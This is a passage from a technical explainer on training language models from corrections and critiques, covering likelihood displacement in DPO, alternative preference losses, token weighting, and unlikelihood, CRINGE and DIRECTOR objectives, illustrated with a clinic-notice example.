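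The first edits did much worse than a random subset of all the edits, though both sets had 277 pairs. The chosen answer in a first-edit pair still contains nearly four disliked passages on average, while pairs from later in the chain have better answers on both sides. This fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. But a random subset is also more varied than a set of first edits, and the study doesn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of variety.

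### What the comparison with A/B pairs can support

The lead over ordinary A/B pairs is larger, 169 points, but the two models differed in more than their data. Every other preference-trained model started from a copy of Llama already trained to imitate the final rewrites, while the A/B model started from Llama without this training. Imitation alone didn't raise the scores, but it may have made the later preference training more effective. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. That was DPO for the A/B pairs and APO-down, a variant that tends to lower the probability of both answers, for all the edit pairs. Since the A/B pairs got the loss that suited them best, the comparison between the full training methods is fair, but it can't show how much of the lead comes from the edits.

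A second gap is that none of the seven models was trained on rewrites Llama produced without human highlights. Scheurer and colleagues found that rewrites made without a critique sometimes fixed its main point anyway, so some of the gain here may come from having a model revise its own work. CH-Wang and colleagues also leave open whether Llama needed the reasons or could have guessed what was wrong from the highlights alone.

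The intermediate versions are the weakest part of a chain of edits. Suppose a longer clinic summary gives the wrong day twice, and the annotator highlights each mention separately. After the first edit, the summary announces a closure on Friday but later tells patients to stay away on Thursday. Some readers would find this worse than a consistent mistake, but the method still labels it "chosen". CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be inconsistent in style or aims and deserve a lower probability than the answer they replaced. The researchers also don't know whether their results with an 8-billion-parameter model hold for frontier models, which are far stronger.

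### Corrections written by people

Llama wrote the corrections in that study, but in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) people corrected the answers of models that describe images. Annotators replaced the parts of an answer that didn't match the picture, on average 2.65 segments in a 64-word answer, and all the corrections to one answer went into a single pair. The researchers reasoned that two independently sampled answers differ in real quality, in shallow habits such as a favourite word, and in random phrasing. Local corrections mostly remove the last two differences, so fewer examples should be enough. About 200 corrected answers did reduce false statements as much as roughly ten times as many ranking labels from another project.

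With all 1,400 corrections, the share of answers containing a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that drop came from extra training on a separate question-answering dataset, which alone brought the rate down to 65.1%. The extra dataset didn't reduce false claims about objects, but the corrections cut their rate from 34.3% to 21.9%.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators' localized corrections of machine translations as preference data. Translators edit a translation to improve it, so each edit already implies a preference, and nobody has to choose between two plausible versions. Imitating the edits first and then training on the preference pairs worked best. From English to Russian, where the starting model often translated its own instructions instead of the text, preference training alone scored only 72.9 on an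 automatic quality metric. Imitation alone scored 93.6, and imitation followed by preference training scored 94.4 to 94.8, depending on the loss. A preference loss can reorder two unlikely translations without making either likely. The result also shows why the head start that CH-Wang and colleagues gave every model except the A/B one could have mattered.

Corrections go out of date when the model changes. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) used about 24,000 Hindi corrections of an older Amazon translation system to try to improve a newer model with 120 billion parameters. The corrected texts stayed close to the old system's wording and were worse than the new model's own translations in most respects, though better in style. Imitating them raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points. DPO and APO-down brought no real improvement,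 changing the share by −0.4 and +0.6 points. A loss that also held the new model to its own translations and limited drift token by token raised it by 14.9 points, and professional translators measured a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Accuracy fell somewhat in both evaluations. APO-down worked for CH-Wang and colleagues, who started from the model's own current answers, so the fit between the corrections and the model may matter as much as the size of the edit.

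In Misra and colleagues' simulated-user experiments, DPO did at least about as well on partial edits as on complete ones, though repetitive outputs may have distorted the comparison.

Splitting a correction into small edits also lets a developer discard some of them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) divides simulated clinicians' edits of hospital summaries into single changes, so that researchers can separate edits that suit one clinician from edits that should apply everywhere. A model trained on a full rewrite learns both kinds together. Eleven nurse practitioners generally found the simulated edits reasonable.

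### Training on the edited words alone

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, compared small corrections with whole texts more directly, though without preference pairs. They gave Qwen3-32B instructions about how to reason, such as thinking in Chinese but answering in English. A script or another model found the first violation and replaced it, usually with one or two tokens. Qwen then continued from the corrected text, and this repeated until the whole response complied.

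The researchers trained on the resulting texts in two ways. Imitating the full texts raised compliance from 13% to 40%, while raising the probability of only the corrected tokens raised it to 87%. This is likely because, in full imitation, the few corrected tokens are far outnumbered by tokens the model would have written anyway. Regenerating the rest of the text after each correction also avoids the inconsistent intermediate versions that a chain of rewrites can contain.

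Along with the gain, accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 57%, while full imitation left it unchanged. The corrections also came from scripts and models applying explicit rules. Violations of such rules are easier to locate than the problem behind a reader's complaint that a summary left something out. Yakovleva and colleagues wrote down a DPO version of their method but didn't test it.

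### Plain DPO on near-identical texts

CH-Wang and colleagues report that plain DPO on stepwise pairs can make training degenerate catastrophically, and call the choice of a suitable loss an open question. Other studies had milder results. DPO left the Hindi translations about as good as before. In the image-description work by Yu, Yao and colleagues, plain DPO did almost as well as a version that gave extra weight to the corrected segments. Of 146 test answers, 57.5% contained a false statement with plain DPO and 55.5% with the weighted version, a difference of about three answers. Those answers were short, and $\beta$ was 0.5, which keeps a model closer to its reference than the 0.1 that CH-Wang and colleagues used. Neither study tested whether these factors explain the milder result.

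Berger and colleagues used identity preference optimization from the start instead of plain DPO, because the edited version is always preferred in their data. This method aims for a fixed gap between the two texts and penalizes the model for overshooting it.

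## Why can training on near-identical pairs make the better answer less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. This likelihood displacement is a particular worry for critiques, because a small correction produces two almost identical texts. It may partly explain why plain DPO degenerated on CH-Wang and colleagues' stepwise edits.

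The loss permits this outcome, but that doesn't explain why training would reach it. Each gradient step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. But both answers depend on the same parameters, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can lower the chosen one's too.

### If each token had its own score

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The clinic will close at 3 pm on": "Friday" (chosen) with probability 0.4, "Thursday" (rejected) with 0.3 and "Monday" with 0.3. The gap in log-probability between Friday and Thursday equals the difference between their scores. If training could move every score freely, it would raise Friday's score, lower Thursday's by the same amount and leave Monday's alone.

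Raising Friday's score by 0.1 and lowering Thursday's by 0.1 gives Friday a probability of 0.436, Thursday 0.268 and Monday 0.296. For a small step, Friday's log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{Friday}} + p_{\text{Thursday}}$. This is 0.9 here and can never be negative, so the chosen token always becomes more likely when the scores can change independently.

### When tokens share a hidden vector

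A real model condenses the prompt and the text so far into one list of numbers, the hidden vector, and has an output vector of the same length for each token. It computes a token's score as the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Since there are far more tokens than entries in the hidden vector, adjusting the hidden vector to change one token's score changes other scores too.

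Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for Friday, (2, −1) for Thursday and (−1, 1) for Monday. A hidden vector of about (0.58, 0.86) then gives the same starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. To widen the gap fastest, training moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected output vectors, which is (1, 0) − (2, −1) = (−1, 1). A step of 0.1 in that direction changes Friday's score by −0.1, Thursday's by −0.3 and Monday's by +0.2.

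| Token | Output vector | Before | After the step, free scores | After the step, shared hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0.400 | 0.436 | 0.381 |
| Thursday (rejected) | (2, −1) | 0.300 | 0.268 | 0.234 |
| Monday | (−1, 1) | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.385 |

In both cases Friday goes from 1.33 to 1.63 times as likely as Thursday, so DPO's loss is the same. But with the shared vector, Friday becomes less likely and Monday becomes the most likely day. A step of 0.5 would give Monday 0.72, Friday 0.22 and Thursday 0.06. Friday's and Thursday's output vectors point in similar directions, so moving away from Thursday also means moving away from Friday. Monday gains because its output vector points in the direction of Friday's vector minus Thursday's.

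The clinic example keeps the output vectors fixed, which affects the result. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, the main study of displacement, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that if the hidden vector is fixed and only the output vectors train, a single chosen token can never lose probability. This counts against an earlier suggestion that displacement happens because pushing the rejected token down mostly benefits tokens that are already likely. If both kinds of vector moved at the same rate in the clinic example, Friday would become more likely, because the output vectors would raise its log-probability by 0.97 per unit of step and the hidden vector would lower it by only 0.3. Friday becomes less likely only if the hidden vector moves more than about three times as fast as the output vectors. That is plausible in a deep network, where every layer below contributes to the hidden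 vector, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

The same reasoning extends to whole answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. A small step of DPO changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

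The chosen answer becomes less likely if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. For near-identical answers the two terms almost cancel, so training on the pair changes the chosen answer's probability very little, and small differences between the gradients determine whether it rises or falls.

### The identical words after the edit

In the pair that corrects only the day, the terms for the shared opening cancel, but the terms for the words "for repairs" don't. These words follow "Friday" in one summary and "Thursday" in the other, so their probabilities can differ. DPO therefore pushes the probability of "for repairs" up after "Friday" and down after "Thursday", although the critic didn't object to those words.

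The two contexts differ by one word, so their hidden vectors are probably similar and the two pushes partly cancel. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the model gives "for" a probability of 0.9 after "Friday" and 0.8 after "Thursday", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. To the extent that the contexts share a score, the net effect lowers "for" in both summaries, including the correct one. The net push would be upward if the model were more confident after "Thursday", which could easily happen because the model wrote the original summary itself.

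One early edit in an 80-word answer is followed by dozens of tokens that both versions share. Training gives each of these a small push unrelated to the critique, and together these pushes can outweigh the one on the corrected word.

### One prompt and one word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large datasets, limited model capacity or the imitation phase that often precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered in a single token whether it agreed. After one round of imitating the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

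| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other forms of "no"; "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
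| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "maybe", "no", "never" |

The chosen token lost probability in every case. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" removes much of what they share, including the negation, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes". They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Similar drops occurred when they skipped the imitation phase and when they replaced DPO with identity preference optimization.

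### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two 2024 chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

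The data never favoured complying over refusing, but the models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another is much like training it to prefer "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues found the same damage when they trained only on pairs in which both answers complied.

### Measuring how similar a pair is

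Razin and colleagues derived a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Add up the hidden vectors at every position of the chosen answer to get $S_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $S_l$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the better answer's probability. With $S_w = (2, 0)$, a rejected answer with $S_l = (1.9, 0.3)$ scores −0.2, and one pointing in a different direction, with $S_l = (0, 2)$, scores −4. A longer rejected answer with $S_l = (4, 0)$ scores +4. The score therefore depends partly on length because hidden vectors from different answers usually have a positive dot product. Razin and colleagues also use a length-normalized version, which averages the hidden vectors instead of adding them.

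To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more severe the displacement. The likelihood of chosen answers fell sharply in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

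That last result is compatible with work by Pal and colleagues, also from 2024, which, as Razin and colleagues describe it, showed in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make the chosen answer less likely. Ordinary preference datasets mostly pair separately written answers, and a difference of a few words in edit distance between such pairs means little. Pairs made from critiques look more like the ones Pal and colleagues studied. A one-word correction also has a CHES score close to zero, since its two sums are almost equal. On the length-normalized scale, that score would probably rank near the top of most datasets.

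### Pairs that interfere with each other

Displacement can also come from other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other answers barely changed, though an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this to semantic correlation, meaning that an update for one answer also affects similar answers to other prompts.

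Corrections of facts are likely to conflict in this way. For example, "Friday" may be the correction in one clinic's notice and the mistake in another's. Razin and colleagues prove that a token tends to lose probability when it is chosen for one prompt and rejected for a similar one. It can also lose probability when the other pair involves two different tokens.

Kim and colleagues' result for a single pair looks milder than Razin and colleagues' result for a single prompt, perhaps partly because Kim and colleagues took only one step. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout, so a developer who checks only the start of training could miss the decline in the chosen answer.

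### Changing the loss

Most remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. The table compares five losses on the earlier clinic example, with $\beta = 0.1$. In the good outcome, the refinement's log-probability rises from −20 to −18 and the original's falls from −12 to −14. In the bad outcome, the refinement's falls to −21 and the original's to −17. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
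|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| DPO-Positive, extra weight 5 | 0.513 | 0.744 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term, weight 0.1 | 2.313 | 2.613 |
| APO-zero | −0.100 | −0.097 |

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the reward gap when the chosen answer drops below its starting probability:

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

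When the chosen answer is above its starting probability, DPO-Positive is plain DPO. Below it, the push on the chosen answer becomes $1 + \lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that such extra weight adds an upward push. But DPO-Positive only protects the starting probability, so a refinement that the model almost never wrote can satisfy it by staying just as rare.

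D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored preference optimization (APO) gives each answer its own loss term. The variant APO-zero minimizes $-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$, where $r$ is $\beta$ times the log of an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The push on each answer is strongest at its starting probability and fades as that probability moves in either direction. The two pushes are equal at the start, so the first step goes in the same direction as DPO's. Once the rejected answer has fallen to $r_l = -3$ with the chosen one still at $r_w = 0$, APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up about 5.5 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO's two pushes remain equal. APO-zero can't easily raise a chosen answer whose probability has already fallen far, because the push on that answer has faded too.

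D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared five training objectives on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and an APO variant did best on every dataset. The best model scored 7.65% higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that closely tracks human rankings of models, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, a leading model in 2024. But APO-down hardly helped on Dhaipule and colleagues' Hindi corrections, so relying on APO alone is risky.

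In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. They prove that, for one gradient step, this changes the chosen answer's log-probability, compared with DPO, by $1 - f$ times a term that depends on the overlap between the two answers' gradients. On UltraFeedback, with a Llama 3 8B model, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so weakening the push on the rejected answer would make the chosen answer more likely in those pairs. But the reward margin, the gap that DPO tries to widen, would shrink for 81.7% of pairs, so they recommend an $f$ close to 1. They report that DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and in direct comparisons.

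UltraFeedback also contains pairs in which both answers are "Female." Plain DPO learns nothing from such a pair because the two terms cancel. With DPO-Shift, a push of strength $1 - f$ remains and makes the shared text more likely, so on near-identical pairs the method amounts to DPO plus a little imitation.

Developers can also train the model to imitate the chosen answer directly, by adding that answer's negative log-probability, multiplied by a weight, to the DPO loss. This pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up in proportion to $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, and the rejected answer can't cancel that push if the weight is large enough. In the refusal experiment this prevented the fall in refusals, and the same combination did best on Misra and colleagues' summaries. But the model again imitates the refinement's stray changes.

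*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as both answers' probabilities falling towards zero. To counter this without an extra imitation term, it replaces the usual measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference model.

### Weighting the changed words

A more targeted option is to give every token its own weight. *MuSC* (2025) gives the general form, which multiplies each token's log-ratio in both answers by a weight before summing them. In the corrected-day example, a developer could give "Friday" and "Thursday" a weight of 1 and "for repairs" a weight of 0. That removes the irrelevant pushes after the edit. It doesn't solve the problem at the changed word, since "Friday" lost probability to "Monday" in the three-token example with no other words involved.

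With a written correction, a simple comparison of the two texts shows which words to weight. For ordinary pairs, researchers have to estimate the weights:

- *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the tokens of the chosen answer with those of the rejected one, so that training doesn't concentrate on unimportant tokens.
- *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops common tokens from both answers, using a frequency cut-off of 0.2% in a sample of 4,000 pairs. This would spare words like "for", but it could also drop the word "not" when adding "not" was the whole correction.
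- AAO, a 2025 method, gives less weight to tokens that closely match a token in the other answer. It ignores context, so it would treat "Thursday" as shared if the corrected summary read "on Friday, not Thursday".

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes AAO's weakness and measures interference directly. It compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen answer and with the average gradient of all the chosen answers in the dataset. If making the rejected token less likely would also make preferred text less likely, the token gets a smaller weight. The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it reduces the penalty on every rejected token but never removes it.

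They trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting model averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO, 41.34 for the best competing method and 39.86 before preference training. Two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for code, account for nearly three quarters of the gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model did worse than before preference training.

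The clearest difference came at low $\beta$, where the model can move further from its reference. DPO did best at about 0.02 and collapsed below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002, where the weighted version reached its best average, 47.82. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so weakening the overall penalty, as DPO-Shift does, doesn't explain the whole gain. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. The test covers ordinary pairs and measures benchmark scores, so it is only indirect evidence about pairs made from corrections.

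Weighting the loss toward corrections has had mixed results. Yu, Yao and colleagues gained little from putting extra weight on the corrected segments. Yakovleva and colleagues did much better by training only on the corrected tokens, but they used no rejected answer, so no term in their loss pushed down the correction's probability.

### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues prefer to fix the problem by filtering the data. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate more than training on every pair with an added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate.

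Filtering out similar pairs would throw away the best evidence from critiques. When a critic points out one wrong day, the resulting pair differs in one word, so the filter would probably discard it. A pair from a vague complaint that led to a complete rewrite is more likely to pass. Most of the pairs discarded in the refusal experiment had little to teach because both answers were refusals, but the pair with the corrected day has a clear lesson. CHES can't distinguish these cases because it measures how similar two answers look to the model, not how much the difference matters to a reader.

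D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results are also evidence against a general rule of avoiding similar pairs. Of their four datasets, the one with minimally revised answers had the most token overlap within pairs and produced the strongest models. Those pairs still differed far more than a one-word correction would, so an intermediate amount of similarity may work best.

Rewriting the text that follows a correction can make the two answers less alike while preserving the correction. Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts it with a correct step from the same starting point. The steps before the mistake then cancel, and the text after it need not be identical. Someone has to find the mistake first, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, but a precise critique already includes its location.

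### When a fall is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's probability can be harmless, because most requests have many good answers and the model may shift to one that is just as good. DPO has improved many models despite this displacement, so Razin and colleagues accept that it may often be benign.

Some of the fall also follows from how the average is calculated. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen answers before they start DPO. If it imitated them perfectly, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the chosen answers would equal minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, so it could never be positive. Suppose the reference model writes each of two chosen answers half the time, and training changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls by 0.09, even if the model now favours the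 better of the two.

Making the better answer less likely can be correct. Kim and colleagues prove that, if answers don't influence each other, DPO lowers the probability of an answer that wins fewer of its comparisons than the model predicts. At the start of training, the model predicts that every answer wins half the time. An answer that beats one rival and loses to two should therefore become less likely, even though one pair labels it "chosen". Lowering the probability of both answers in a pair can also be right when the model already writes better ones, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for that situation.

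These arguments apply less well to corrections. A refinement is usually text the model rarely writes, and training is meant to make its improvements more common. There may also be few acceptable alternatives. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often lowers scores on mathematics, where few answers are correct and almost any displacement is harmful. The clinic notice has only one correct day, so moving from "Friday" to "Monday" does not help.

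When training on corrections, developers should track the probability of "Friday" at the corrected position as well as the loss. If they imitated the refinements first, they should compare that probability with its value before imitation, since imitation raises it and a small fall afterward is expected. They should also sample new answers from the trained model. Razin and colleagues can identify many of the pairs that cause displacement, but they have no general way to predict which answers will gain the lost probability.

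## How can a loss push a model away from text that people flagged?

People often flag an answer without anyone writing a better one. For example, a user might click thumbs-down or comment that the answer gives the wrong day. DPO then has no chosen answer to compare with the rejected one, so training can only make the flagged text less likely.

The crudest way to push a model away from flagged text is to reverse likelihood training and minimize $\log p$ instead of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a flagged token. This loss has no lower limit, and it pushes the token's score down with a strength of $1 - p$, which grows as the token becomes less likely. If the flagged token is "Thursday", the push is 0.4 when its probability is 0.6, and 0.99 when its probability has fallen to 0.01. Training would keep changing the model long after it had stopped writing "Thursday", and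 the model uses the same parameters to produce all its other text.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss whose push fades as the token becomes rare. For a flagged token $c$ to which the model gives probability $p_c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_c).$$

The loss is zero when $p_c$ is zero. To find the gradient, let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$. Raising $s_c$ by a small amount raises $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1 - p_c)$, and raising any other score $s_i$ lowers $p_c$ at the rate $p_c p_i$. Dividing both by $1 - p_c$, as the logarithm requires, gives

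$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial s_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial s_i} = -\,p_c\,\frac{p_i}{1 - p_c}.$$

Training lowers the flagged token's score by an amount proportional to that token's probability, and raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their own probabilities.

Suppose the model has written "The clinic will close at 3 pm on" and gives Thursday a probability of 0.6, Friday 0.25 and Monday 0.15. If Thursday is the flagged word, the unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1 - 0.6) \approx 0.92$. The table compares the result of one large step (size 1) on freely adjustable scores with that of removing Thursday from the list.

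| Token | Before | Push on score | After the step | Thursday struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday (flagged) | 0.600 | −0.600 | 0.374 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.250 | +0.375 | 0.413 | 0.625 |
| Monday | 0.150 | +0.225 | 0.213 | 0.375 |

Friday holds 62.5% of the probability not on Thursday, but it receives 72% of the probability that the step takes from Thursday (69% for a very small step), because its score also rises faster than Monday's. Unlikelihood therefore favours whatever the model already ranked next. If the model had given Monday 0.25 and Friday 0.15, the loss would have been the same and Monday would have become the most likely day. The loss only penalises the day the critique ruled out and contains no information about which other day is correct.

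The answer leaves out the nurse, so the nearest token the loss could penalize is the marker that ends the answer after "repairs". Penalizing that marker would make the model write more, but wouldn't make it mention the nurse.

For longer texts, the loss is the sum of the token losses at the flagged positions. A single loss on the whole text, $-\log(1 - \pi(y \mid x))$, would barely train the model because it starts near zero. For example, a summary with a log-probability of −12 has a probability of about 0.000006.

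Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, which a script can detect. Their token-level version runs alongside ordinary likelihood training and penalizes words that appeared earlier in the passage. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and the loss penalizes every token that a script flags as part of a repeated phrase. Using both versions together cut the share of repeated four-word phrases in the output of a small model trained on Wikipedia from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Crowd workers preferred the new model's continuations in 41 of 50 comparisons. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

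### Penalizing contradictions

Contradictions are closer than repeated phrases to what critics complain about, and no simple script can find them. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used a dataset of paired dialogue lines, with each second line labeled as following from the first, unrelated to it or contradicting it. They applied likelihood training to the lines that followed or were unrelated, and unlikelihood training to every token of the contradicting lines.

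Before unlikelihood training, the model often assigned lower perplexity to contradictions than to consistent replies, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the earlier line. It gave an unrelated line lower perplexity than a contradicting one only 18% of the time. Training raised this to 78%, and in full dialogues the rate rose from about 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9.

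One of their examples shows that the model did not just learn to avoid certain words. When a speaker said they didn't like running, training raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker said they did like running, the pattern reversed. The same sentence can be right in one context and wrong in another, so the good examples keep the model from avoiding words that the bad examples penalize.

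The loss also made some consistent replies less likely. On the paired lines, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for consistent replies that crowd workers' annotations linked only indirectly to the first line. Because the tests compared ready-made lines, they measured which line the model assigns a higher probability, not how often it contradicts itself in conversation.

### What takes the place of the flagged word

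Lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of others. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that unlikelihood also promotes tokens unrelated to the mistake. This looks like a small problem when scores are freely adjustable, because a rare token's score barely rises. But in a real network the tokens share a hidden vector, and that affects which tokens gain probability. With the output vectors from the displacement example, (1, 0) for Friday, (2, −1) for Thursday and (−1, 1) for Monday, an unlikelihood step of 0.1 on the hidden vector lowers Thursday from 0.60 to 0.52. Friday rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, while Monday rises from 0.15 to 0.21. Over 80% of the freed probability goes to Monday, the other wrong day.

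Training on the right word as well doesn't entirely fix this. If training raises the likelihood of Friday and applies unlikelihood to Thursday with equal weight, Monday's score still gets a small upward push of 0.075, whereas likelihood training alone would push it down by 0.15. With Welleck and colleagues' gradient, this happens whenever the two losses have equal weight and the flagged token has a probability above 0.5.

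Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a contrastive loss, which raises the correct next token's score relative to recently used tokens and leaves all other scores alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on Wikipedia text with each loss. After ordinary likelihood training, 50.9% of the four-word phrases it wrote were repeats, compared with 14.4% with both versions of unlikelihood and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.7 on 512-token passages, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on 50-token passages. It also requires the correct token, which a flagged answer doesn't supply.

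### CRINGE: borrowing the alternative from the model

The CRINGE loss fills that gap with a guess. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, take the model's highest-scoring tokens at the flagged position, leave out the flagged one, and sample an alternative from the rest according to their probabilities. If $s^-$ is the flagged token's score and $s^+$ the alternative's, the loss is

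$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right).$$

It shrinks as the alternative's lead grows. Good examples receive ordinary likelihood training, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much the flagged ones count.

In the clinic example, CRINGE draws Friday as the alternative 62.5% of the time and Monday 37.5% of the time. When it draws Friday, training pushes Friday's score up and Thursday's down by 0.71. When it draws Monday, training pushes Monday's score up by 0.80. So more than a third of updates promote the wrong day. Even when CRINGE draws Friday, most of the probability taken from Thursday would go to Monday because of the shared hidden vector above. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to offer reasonable candidates.

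Repeated rounds of training can fix some of this. After each round, the model writes new answers to the training prompts, a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labels them, and the model is trained again on the enlarged dataset. If the model has replaced Thursday with Monday, the next round can flag Monday, but only if the classifier recognizes the new mistake. To do that, it would have to compare the summary with the notice.

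### Director: a second opinion at each word

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, keep the judgment out of the word probabilities. They add a second output layer to the language model. The first layer predicts the next token as usual. For every token in the vocabulary, the second layer estimates the probability that choosing it would be acceptable. Both layers share the rest of the network, and training alternates between ordinary text and labelled examples. When the model writes, it combines the two:

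$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\; P_{\text{class}}(\text{acceptable} \mid x_{1:t})^{\gamma}.$$

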